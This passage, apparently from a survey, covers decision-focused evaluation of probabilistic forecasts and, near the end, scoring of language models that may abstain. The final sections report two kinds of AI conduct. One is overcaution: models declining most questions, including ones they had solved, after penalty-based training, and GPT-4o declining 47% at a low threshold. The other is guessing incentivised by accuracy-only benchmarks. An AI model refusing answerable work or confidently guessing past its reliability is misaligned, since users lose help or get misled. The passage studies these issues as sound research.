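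To recalibrate a model, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly search for the division into K regions with the largest gaps and shift the forecasts in each region by its average gap. Because a model that always predicts the base rate would also be decision-calibrated, they start from an existing model and guarantee that recalibration does not increase its squared error, apart from a small sampling error.

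One test of the method used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, and a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. When the choice was whether to treat, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied, but the two almost matched after recalibration. Another test used 500 random loss functions with three actions. The average and worst gaps between expected and true loss both shrank within about five steps, and ended smaller than with Dirichlet calibration, an earlier method.

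The losses fell only slightly, so the main benefit was knowing them in advance. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the improvement was smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. The classifiers are now old, and the random losses may not resemble those of real hospitals.

### Losses that an average cannot settle

A forecast of a quantity often gives only its average. An average of 10 mm of rain could mean exactly 10 mm, or an even chance of 0 or 20 mm. A farmer whose field floods above 15 mm needs to know which. This farmer's loss is nonlinear in the rainfall, so the average does not determine the expected loss.

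One solution is to forecast more features of the outcome, such as the chance of more than 15 mm, until every user's loss is a weighted sum of them. But some families of losses need a huge or even infinite number of features. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if users best-respond exactly, even checking a model for decision calibration takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of features.

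The number of features no longer matters if users respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × forecast loss). With β = 20 and forecast losses of 0.2 and 0.3, a user would take the better action 88% of the time, and their average forecast loss would be 0.012 higher than if they always took it. For users like this, Tang and colleagues can recalibrate any starting model without increasing its squared error, and the amount of data needed depends only on the number of actions and the accuracy required. Economists have long used the same formula to describe how people choose, so it may fit human users better than assuming they always take the action with the lowest forecast loss.

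### U-calibration

The recalibration methods above assume that future cases resemble past ones, but U-calibration does not. A forecaster makes T forecasts in a row, and an opponent may choose the outcomes. The benchmark is the best fixed forecast, the base rate over all T rounds, which is known only at the end. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret against this benchmark for any user whose losses lie within fixed bounds.

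Calibrated forecasts also have a low U-calibration error, but calibration is harder to achieve. According to Gopalan and Hu, the total calibration error over T rounds must in the worst case grow at least as fast as T^0.544, and the best known methods improve only slightly on T^(2/3). Kleinberg and colleagues achieve a U-calibration error that grows as √T, the best possible rate. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, T^0.544 is about 150, T^(2/3) is about 460 and √T is 100.

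Every proper score is a mixture of protection problems, so if the method works for farmers with every cost ratio, it works for all users up to a factor of two. The forecaster draws each forecast at random around the event's frequency so far, with the spread chosen so that every farmer protects exactly as often as they would by running Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, on their own losses. Some randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise.

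With K possible outcomes, the rate becomes K√T and the promise is slightly weaker. It limits the expected regret of each user whose loss is fixed in advance, but not the expected regret of whichever user does worst after the random forecasts are drawn. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that this difference rarely matters in practice. In 2024, Luo and others improved the rate to √(KT), the best possible in the worst case.

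Some users could do better than √T on their own. A user with squared-error loss can forecast the event's frequency so far and have a total regret of only about log T. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, show that the earlier methods don't achieve this lower regret for such users. If the event never happens, the method for yes-or-no events still reports a probability of 1 at least 12% of the time in rounds 2 to √T + 1. Over 10,000 rounds, this gives the user an expected regret of at least 12, while forecasting the frequency so far would have given almost none.

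Frongillo and colleagues solve the problem by adding noise that shrinks as the record grows. A single forecaster then gives a regret of about √T for every user with a bounded loss, and about log T for users whose loss changes smoothly with the forecast. With K outcomes, the √T rate is multiplied by K^(5/4), so combining the two guarantees adds more regret for users with abrupt losses when there are many outcomes.

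### Calibration decision loss

The best fixed forecast can be an easy benchmark. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.25 on 50 nights without frost and 0.75 on 50 nights with frost. Every report is closer to the outcome than the base rate of 0.5 is, so no user does worse with the reports than with the base rate, and the U-calibration error is zero. But a farmer with c = 0.2 covers the plants every night and pays 20 in total. The same farmer would have paid 10 if they had known that a report of 0.25 meant no frost.

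Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use these forecasts to show how U-calibration differs from their measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL). For each user, they take the loss from acting on the forecasts at face value and subtract the lowest loss the user could get from any fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions. The CDL is the largest such difference, per case, across all users whose losses lie between 0 and 1.

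The farmer's missed saving means that the CDL here is at least 0.1. Another user raises this lower bound to 0.25. Suppose this user loses 1 for a wrong answer and slightly less than 0.25 for deferring. They always defer, although answering yes or no according to the report would have been right every time.

The CDL is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but it can be much smaller than the ECE. If the reports are spread evenly and each is 0.05 too high, the ECE is 0.05. A farmer acts wrongly only when c lies between the report and the true probability, which happens in about 5% of cases, and the mistake is then small, so the CDL is at most 0.0026. Because of this difference, Hu and Wu can keep the total CDL for yes-or-no events to about √T log T, which no forecaster can achieve for the ECE. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that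 when events have many possible outcomes, calibration can take a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed.

Kleinberg and colleagues think the stricter benchmark matters most when someone who cares about the user's action controls the outcome, as in a game. They see no obvious benefit over U-calibration for events like the weather. The example of the farmer who paid twice as much as necessary gives reason to doubt this, at least when a pattern in the reports lasts long enough for users to learn it.

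### Measuring the loss, and forecasts near a threshold

A finite sample can give a badly misleading CDL. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose reports are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Each report occurs only once in a sample, so in hindsight a user could have matched every report to its outcome. The sample CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however many forecasts are collected, although the true value is zero. The paper proves that any measure that protects every user who best-responds exactly must have this problem.

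Their solution is to change how users respond. Roughly, users round each report before acting on it, so many cases share the same rounded value and the evaluator can see how often the event follows. Bairaktari and colleagues construct a measure that protects users who round this way, and an evaluator can estimate it with nearly the smallest possible error.

Exact best-responding also causes trouble when forecasts lie close to a threshold. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, it never rains after a forecast of 50.01% and always rains after one of 49.99%. Both forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated forecast of 50%. The smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as almost the same, is therefore about 0.0001. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

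If the forecasts are within ε of calibrated ones on average, adding suitable random noise reduces the CDL to the order of √ε. Noise of size s moves the reports by about s, but it also blurs together reports that differ by ε, which leaves a bias of about ε/s. These two errors are equal when s = √ε. For the umbrella forecasts, s is 0.01, and noise of that size makes the user right about half the time, as a constant 50% forecast would. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other way of adjusting the forecasts achieves a better rate.

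### Omniprediction

A constant forecast at the base rate has no U-calibration error and no CDL. To rule it out, the benchmark must include alternatives that use more information. In the earlier example, the probability of frost was 0.05 on cloudy nights and 0.2 on clear ones, so the base rate was 0.125. A farmer with c = 0.15 who hears 0.125 every night never covers the plants and loses 0.125 per night on average. Covering them only on clear nights would reduce the loss to 0.1.

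Omniprediction, which Gopalan, Kalai and others introduced in 2022, uses such rivals. The provider chooses a set of losses and a set of rival predictors, which can use inputs such as cloud cover. A model is an ε-omnipredictor if, for every loss in the set, users who best-respond to it do at most ε worse than they would with the best rival for that loss.

One way to build an omnipredictor is multicalibration, or calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases. A constant forecast of 0.125 fails this test because frost comes on 20% of clear nights. Gopalan and Hu justify the test by noting that a model can be calibrated for patients overall but not for a small group with a particular medical history. They call the connection to omniprediction surprising because multicalibration does not refer to any user's loss.

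*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) instead combines decision calibration with a related condition on the rivals. The resulting bound holds even against a different rival for each of the user's actions.

Richer sets of groups and rivals need more data and computation. The strength of the promise also depends on the rivals. If none of them uses cloud cover, the constant forecast may still qualify.

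| | Benchmark | Users covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | other users' best responses to the same forecasts | a chosen set, such as all users with K actions | data polynomial in K and the number of classes |
| U-calibration | best fixed forecast | all with bounded losses | total regret of about √T |
| Low CDL | best reading of the same forecasts | all with bounded losses | total of about √T log T for yes-or-no events |
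| Omniprediction | best of a chosen set of rivals | a chosen set | data and computation that grow with the set of rivals |

The value of these promises depends on the user's stakes. A CDL of 0.01 means that a user who trusts the forecasts loses at most 1% of the difference between their best and worst results. For a hospital where that difference is $1 million, this could be $10,000 per decision. The same CDL therefore protects a user who faces a rare but ruinous loss much less than one whose mistakes are all small.

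## When should one decision's loss be the measure?

One decision's loss is the right measure when the evaluator knows the decision well. A hospital buying a model for a single treatment can score each candidate by the losses its own patients would bear, so it doesn't need a guarantee that covers every possible user. This works only if the evaluator knows the available actions and their losses, those losses stay about the same, and users act on the reports in the way the score assumes. Under these conditions, a general score is only a proxy for the decision loss and can rank the wrong model first, as the Brier score did with the two frost forecasters.

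Decision losses also put different kinds of failure on one scale. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the size of the forecast error is not enough to compare a poorly calibrated probability, a late warning and an unprofitable trade.

### Actions, costs and frequencies

If the evaluator overlooks an action, the score may test the wrong part of the forecast. A farmer whose only option is a full cover costing 0.3 of a crop needs to know whether the probability of frost is above 0.3. If the light cover from the earlier example comes on the market, the thresholds become 0.1 and 0.5. A model that reports 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2 does the farmer no harm before then, but afterwards the same error raises the farmer's expected loss by 0.05 of a crop per night.

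The frequency of the event matters too. Flores and colleagues assume that it is the same when evaluators test a model and when people use it. The earlier example of a fatal but curable disease shows what can happen otherwise. The sensitive test detected 95% of sick patients and cleared 50% of healthy ones, and the specific test's figures were the other way round. If a share π of patients is sick, then

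regret of sensitive test − regret of specific test
= 0.45 × c(1 − π) − 0.45 × (1 − c)π
= 0.45 × (c − π).

At a cost ratio of 0.1, the sensitive test is better when 20% of patients are sick, and the specific test is better when 5% are. A hospital that compares the tests on patients referred by specialists could therefore choose the wrong one for general screening, even if the cost ratio is the same in both settings.

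### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort decisions by two properties. The first is whether the decisions are independent or subject to a quota. Prescribing a drug that is in good supply is an independent decision. Under a quota, K cases receive the action however high or low their probabilities are, so a patient with a 30% risk might get a hospital bed on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The second property is whether the evaluator knows the threshold or quota when choosing the model.

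| | Independent decisions | Quota of K cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | net benefit (or accuracy, if c = 1/2) | precision or recall among the top K |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score or log score, limited to plausible cost ratios where possible | AUC |

Precision is the share of selected cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the model selects. When K is fixed, both measures rank models by the number of real cases in the top K, as in the intensive-care example. An evaluator who knows the quota therefore doesn't need to know how much loss each kind of error causes.

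A hospital has to buy a model before it meets the patients, so their thresholds are uncertain at that point, even if a doctor may later learn each one in the consulting room. Flores and colleagues think most real uses involve independent decisions with uncertain thresholds. If they are right, the average loss over a plausible interval of thresholds is a better default measure than the loss at one exact threshold.

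Using a measure from the wrong cell can change the choice of model. In one of their comparisons on breast-cancer data, logistic regression ranked patients better than a tree-based model, but the tree-based model had lower average regret because it was much better calibrated. Choosing by AUC would suit a clinic with a varying number of places, but it could mislead doctors who can treat everyone above their own thresholds.

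### Errors on the same side of the threshold

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.99, and one model reports 0.99 while another reports 0.51. No amount of data will separate the two models at a threshold of 0.5, because both reports lead to the same action. If the cost ratio then rises to 0.6, users of the second model stop protecting themselves and have an expected loss of 0.99 instead of 0.6.

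The old comparison no longer holds once the threshold changes. An evaluator who kept the probabilities can calculate the losses at the new threshold, but one who kept only the verdicts has to run the models again.

### Forty cases in a thousand

A comparison at one threshold can also rest on very few cases. Suppose two models forecast frost on 1,000 nights for a farmer with c = 0.2, and they prompt different actions on only 40 of them. On each of these 40 nights, model A's report is above 0.2 and model B's is below it. If frost comes on 12 of the nights, a farmer who follows A is better off by 0.8 on each of those and worse off by 0.2 on each of the other 28:

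12 × 0.8 − 28 × 0.2 = 4 crops, or 0.004 per night.

The difference is zero on the remaining 960 nights. The uncertainty therefore comes from the 40:

variance per night = (12 × 0.8² + 28 × 0.2²)/1,000 − 0.004² = 0.0088
standard error = √(0.0088/1,000) = 0.0030.

The 95% interval for A's advantage is 0.004 ± 0.0058 per night. Over the 1,000 nights, A could be from 1.8 crops worse to 9.8 crops better. Four fewer frosts among the 40 nights would have left the models tied. The evaluator would need about 4,300 nights to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.004 per night.

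The Brier score uses the forecast from every night. If A's probabilities are exactly right and B's are each wrong by 0.1, A's expected advantage in Brier score is 0.01, and the 95% interval from 1,000 nights extends at most 0.006 either side. So 1,000 nights are enough to show that A is more accurate. But when both models are imperfect, the one with the clearly better Brier score may still be worse for this farmer.

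Real cases are often less independent than these calculations assume, because neighbouring fields tend to freeze on the same nights. The 1,251 planning problems in Forecast Workflow Bench cover only 16 dates, and Nagashima warns that the weather could link results across sites. GPT-6 Astra came first again in a repeat run on 100 of the cases, but the 95% interval for its lead over the best fixed policy included zero.

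### Training on the decision loss

An evaluator who has chosen a decision loss might also want to train the model on it, which is called decision-focused learning. The usual alternative is to fit the model by maximum likelihood, which minimises the log score, and then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss under its forecasts.

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example in which the better-fitting model leads to worse decisions. A driver chooses between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost depends on conditions, which are measured from 0 to 8. The better choice changes when conditions are at about 1. A least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the change at 4, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever conditions are between 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse but puts the change at the correct point. Squared error rewards a good fit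 everywhere, including where the choice of route is obvious.

The advantage of decision-focused learning depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues prove in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) that with enough data and a well-specified model, fitting by likelihood is better. It gives a better distribution of regret, not only a better average, because it extracts the most information about the parameters. If the model is misspecified, decision-focused learning with enough data has regret no larger than likelihood's, and often smaller.

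The stocking problem shows both effects. Suppose the shop loses $4 on each missed sale and $1 on each unsold unit, and models demand with an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is its mean. Fitting by likelihood sets this parameter to the average of past demand, and the shop then orders 1.61 times that average, the model's 0.8-quantile. Fitting by decision loss sets the parameter so that the shop orders the amount that would have cost least over the recorded months, roughly the 0.8-quantile of recorded demand.

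The table gives the approximate expected regret per month, measured against the best order for the true distribution. Mean demand is 1,650 units in every case.

| True demand | Months of data | Fit by likelihood | Fit by decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (well specified) | 100 | $21 | $33 |
| Exponential (well specified) | 1,000 | $2 | $3 |
| Lognormal (misspecified) | 100 | $59 | $33 |
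| Lognormal (misspecified) | 1,000 | $34 | $3 |

If demand is exponential, the average gives the steadier estimate because it uses the exact demand in every month. If demand is lognormal, fitting by likelihood moves the shop's order towards about 2,650 units, when the best order is 2,320. This mistake costs $31 a month however much data the shop collects.

Under the 2023 theorem, even a tiny misspecification can reverse the ranking when data is unlimited, which is awkward because every real model is at least slightly wrong. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sudden switch with a gradual one by studying the chance of a large regret at each sample size. Decision-focused learning is better when the misspecification is large enough. When the model is nearly right, likelihood can make extremely large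 regrets less common, but its advantage is fairly small.

Problems with a linear objective, such as finding the cheapest route, show a similar pattern. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Hu and others that training on squared error can be faster at learning from data than decision-focused methods when the model is well specified. Liu explains that turning forecasts into decisions discards much of the information in the data, which helps a misspecified model fit what matters for the decision but slows learning in a well-specified one.

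Experiments with misspecified models generally favour training on the decision. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) fitted linear models to increasingly nonlinear transport costs. Its method trained on the decision rule it would later use. A second method, which applied robust decisions only after training, predicted more accurately, but its decision loss was similar or higher. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ordinary training gave a model for scheduling calls in a maternal-health programme a lower prediction loss but did not improve its schedules.

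One practical drawback of decision-focused learning is that the decision loss often gives a training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. In the farmer's case, the loss stays flat as the forecast moves from 0.9 to 0.21, then jumps at the threshold of 0.2. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) addresses this by adding information from the ordinary prediction loss to each update. Other researchers train on smooth approximations of the decision loss.

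The model's outputs may also stop being useful as forecasts. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), networks trained on an advertising-style budget problem made the best allocations but had the worst squared errors. One network's predictions looked completely unlike the true values. Such a model may serve its own decision well, but another user with a different loss could not safely rely on it. A provider with many users has good reason to train on a proper score and use the decision loss only to choose between the finished models.

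### Decisions that are only partly known

Sometimes an evaluator can observe or simulate the losses from a decision but has no simple formula for them. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, propose learning a suitable score from examples. They start from a weighted version of the CRPS,

weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz,

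where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. The squared term is the Brier score for that threshold, and w(z) is the threshold's weight. A neural network learns weights that make the score follow the decision losses as closely as possible. The score stays proper as long as no weight is negative.

A perfect match is not always possible. Shahroudi and colleagues give the example of a forecast that spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1. Its log score is 0 whatever the outcome, but its CRPS varies from 1/12 to 1/3, so no rescaling of the log score can reproduce the CRPS. The match would also be imperfect in the frost problem. Even if the network put all the weight on the temperature that kills the crop, the result would be the Brier score for frost, which averages over every cost ratio instead of using the farmer's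 own c.

In Forecast Workflow Bench, the costs of unused capacity and unmet demand are known, but the importance of saving money on forecasts is a matter of judgment. Nagashima combines them as

score = ½ × [(decision loss − loss with perfect foresight)/scale + spending/budget].

The scale is the free hour-of-day method's usual regret, meaning its loss minus the loss with perfect foresight. Spending the whole budget therefore counts as much as that usual regret. Differences between agents are easier to see in regret than in loss. GPT-6 Astra's decision loss was only 4% lower than the free method's, but its regret was about a quarter lower.

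The relative weight of decision loss and spending affects both the methods' ranking and the agents' behaviour. When Nagashima gave decision loss three-quarters of the weight, always buying forecasts from a cheap model overtook the free method. Nagashima also found that, on 16 cases, asking GPT-6 Astra to minimise the combined score instead of decision loss alone cut its spending by 98.5% and raised its decision loss by 1.6%. The same change did not significantly improve the combined score of GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model.

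### Users who do not best-respond

All these measures assume that users take the best action for the report they receive, but there is evidence that many do not. Xu and colleagues cite the M6 forecasting competition, which covered both forecasts and investments, as showing that predictive skill is different from making profitable decisions.

The agents in Forecast Workflow Bench knew the costs and had a tool that calculated good plans from any forecast they chose, but all eight set-ups of the models Nagashima ran locally scored worse than using the free hour-of-day method every time. Some of the poor scores came from invalid plans, but one set-up produced a valid plan in every case and still scored 1.05, against 0.51 for the free method. In one case, Gemma 4 12B spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day it was planning for, and submitted a free plan.

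Other users learn to correct a model's reports, so they do better than the assumption implies. Flores and colleagues cite work showing that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model has the same effect as recalibrating it. The two frost forecasters from earlier show how much the user's behaviour can matter. On clear nights, A reported 0.08 and B reported 0.5, and the farmer's cost ratio was 0.1.

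| How the farmer uses the reports | Expected loss per night with A | Expected loss per night with B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Has learned what they mean from past nights | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Distrusts them and protects only above 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

B is better only for a farmer who takes the reports at face value. An evaluator who assumes that users take the best action given the forecast measures how useful it could be to such a user. To find out how useful it is in practice, the evaluator has to observe what users do, perhaps by giving different models to similar groups and comparing their losses.

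Actual losses are a poor basis for rewarding the forecaster, however, because the score may no longer be proper. If a forecaster believes the probability of frost is 0.2, an honest report to the distrustful farmer has an expected loss of 0.2. Reporting 0.7 would make the farmer cover the plants and reduce the expected loss to 0.1. The exaggeration helps this farmer but misleads anyone else who reads the forecast.

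### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator could put these points together as follows.

1. Ask the users to list their actions and the loss from each action under each outcome. Check whether they expect new actions, different costs or a change in how often the event happens.
2. Find out whether the decisions are independent or subject to a quota, and choose the measure from the table of decision types. If users can give only a range for the threshold, average the regret over that range. If they cannot give even a range, use a general proper score.
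3. Compare a sample of past reports with what users did. If they often departed from the best response, calculate the losses from their actual behaviour as well.
4. Run the candidate models on a large set of cases and count how often they prompt different actions. This step doesn't require any outcomes, and it shows whether a comparison at one threshold could be precise enough to be useful.
5. Collect outcomes. If they are expensive, start with the cases in which the actions differ, since the others cannot affect the difference in decision loss. A random sample of the rest is still necessary for checking calibration.
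6. Report the difference in loss with a 95% interval, treating cases from the same date or place as a group. Give a proper score alongside it, and keep the original probabilities.
7. Repeat the calculation with slightly different thresholds and event frequencies. If the ranking changes, ask the users for better estimates of their costs before choosing.
8. If the interval for the decision loss includes differences large enough to matter in both directions, collect more cases. If that is impractical, prefer the model with the better average regret over the plausible thresholds.

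## How should answers be scored when a model may decline to answer?

The score should penalize wrong answers according to the harm they do to the user. Accuracy has no such penalty, since it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and declining earns none, so answering scores higher on average even when p is 1%.

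Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this for any belief about the correct answer. If one of finitely many possible answers is correct, at least one must have a positive probability, and giving that answer has a better expected score than declining.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

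| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. The two scores are equal when L ≈ 0.08, so GPT-5-mini is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

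### The abstention threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, so that higher scores are better. The expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

This is positive exactly when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

This t is the abstention threshold. Answering scores better than declining when the probability of being correct is above t. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it.

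Suppose a correct answer saves an engineer 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. Then L = 3 and t = 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should decline.

An evaluator can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. With t = 0.75, answering earns p on average, so it still beats declining only when p exceeds 0.75. This is the farmer's protection problem with a wrong answer in place of frost and a cost ratio of 1 − t. The score is therefore one of the simple parts that make up every proper score.

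On this second scale, a model's advantage over declining every question is

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t),

where coverage is the share of questions it answers. At t = 0.75, a model that answers 40% of questions and gets 85% of those right has an advantage of 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. A model that answers everything and gets 70% right does 0.05 worse than one that declines everything, even though it gives about twice as many correct answers as the first model.

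### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for declining. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But WildBench may still score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors, because its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors.

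Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) cannot fix this. Developers choose between models largely by their scores on the main benchmarks, and a method that reduces errors by making a model decline more often usually lowers its accuracy too. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A penalty of 1/3 point for each wrong answer would reduce that expected score to zero, but would still reward a guess with a 30% chance of being right. Ravikumar proposes counting correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Readers could then apply their own penalty, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Ravikumar also cites a 2025 index with a penalty of 1 point, on which only 3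 of 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones.

A calibration measure cannot replace a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but users who ignore its stated confidence will still act on its wrong answers.

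### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for the number of people an elevator can carry may be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The rule might be that declining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, or that declining earns no credit and the model should always guess. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini declined to answer only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

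In February 2026, they ran a larger test on four frontier models to see whether different scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check. In this check, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines.

The table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it. The last two columns are for the models without the check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes those figures from the study's supplementary data.

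| | Accuracy, no rule stated | L = 1, stated | L = 3, stated (no check) | L = 9, stated (no check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, because it discarded some correct answers along with the wrong ones. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At L = 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

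Kalai and colleagues also found that the check improved accuracy when the prompt told the models to guess. However, when the two answers disagreed in that condition, the system picked the better one instead of declining, so the result does not show that the same way of declining helps at every penalty.

All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Their scores without the check were negative at L = 3 (t = 0.75) and L = 9 (t = 0.9), so they would have scored higher by declining all 4,326 questions. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at L = 3 were correct, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The very low scores at L = 9 partly reflect the size of the penalty. On the scale where declining earns t, the models scored 0.01 to 0.08 less than they would have by declining everything at t = 0.75, and 0.10 to 0.15 less at t = 0.9. Stronger models have since replaced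 all four and may be less overconfident.

Open rubrics also leave out some of what matters in ordinary use. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and the three-way score has no separate category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912".

### Why more abstention is not obedience

A model may decline more often because of a prompt's wording rather than the threshold it states. Moon separated the two effects in 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues at several thresholds, with or without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions that the checkpoints declined.

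| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2) and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were obeying a strict threshold, but with the line they declined just as often when the threshold was lenient.

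Four other open models declined between 38% and 66% of the questions with the extra line, so they had room to abstain more, but the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points. The limited room for an increase above 93% abstention therefore does not explain the result.

A model follows the threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct is above t. An evaluator can't observe that probability, but can check whether the model declines a question at one threshold and answers it at a higher one, which a model that follows the threshold should never do. Without the extra line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might have changed a model's confidence, which could explain some of these reversals.

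Reversals were rare with the extra line. This would be consistent with obedience if the models gave nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, but that confidence would be much too low. A calibrated estimate put the chance of a correct answer above 50% for an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those questions were correct.

Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold without having to estimate anything. The prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that applied the threshold correctly would switch from abstaining to answering at 50% when t = 0.5 and at 90% when t = 0.9. The final version of OLMo 3, one of the four models, switched at about 55% and 68%. Several other checkpoints responded even less to the change in threshold.

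Frontier models, unlike the open models, declined more often as the threshold rose. When Moon ran the final versions of the four open models on 200 questions from a revised SimpleQA, none declined detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. Their scores at L = 3 ranged from −0.36 to −2.47, compared with −0.05 to −0.31 for the frontier models, though this comparison is rough because the questions and graders differed. The frontier models' main fault was answering too often for their accuracy. Moon also cites the opposite fault in GPT-4o, which declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

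### Training a model to decline

A developer could instead include the penalty in the model's training reward. The simplest method uses one fixed penalty, but the model may then learn to answer everything or nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose average accuracy put the critical penalty, the threshold between these two outcomes, at 2.34. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model declined 1% to 3% of problems. With four times the critical penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

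*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a model answers nearly everything and its average accuracy is below t. Answering then loses points on average, so training makes the model less likely to answer. This includes easy questions, because the same parameters handle all questions. Once the model hardly ever answers, there are too few correct answers for training to reverse the change. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull weakens by the same factor.

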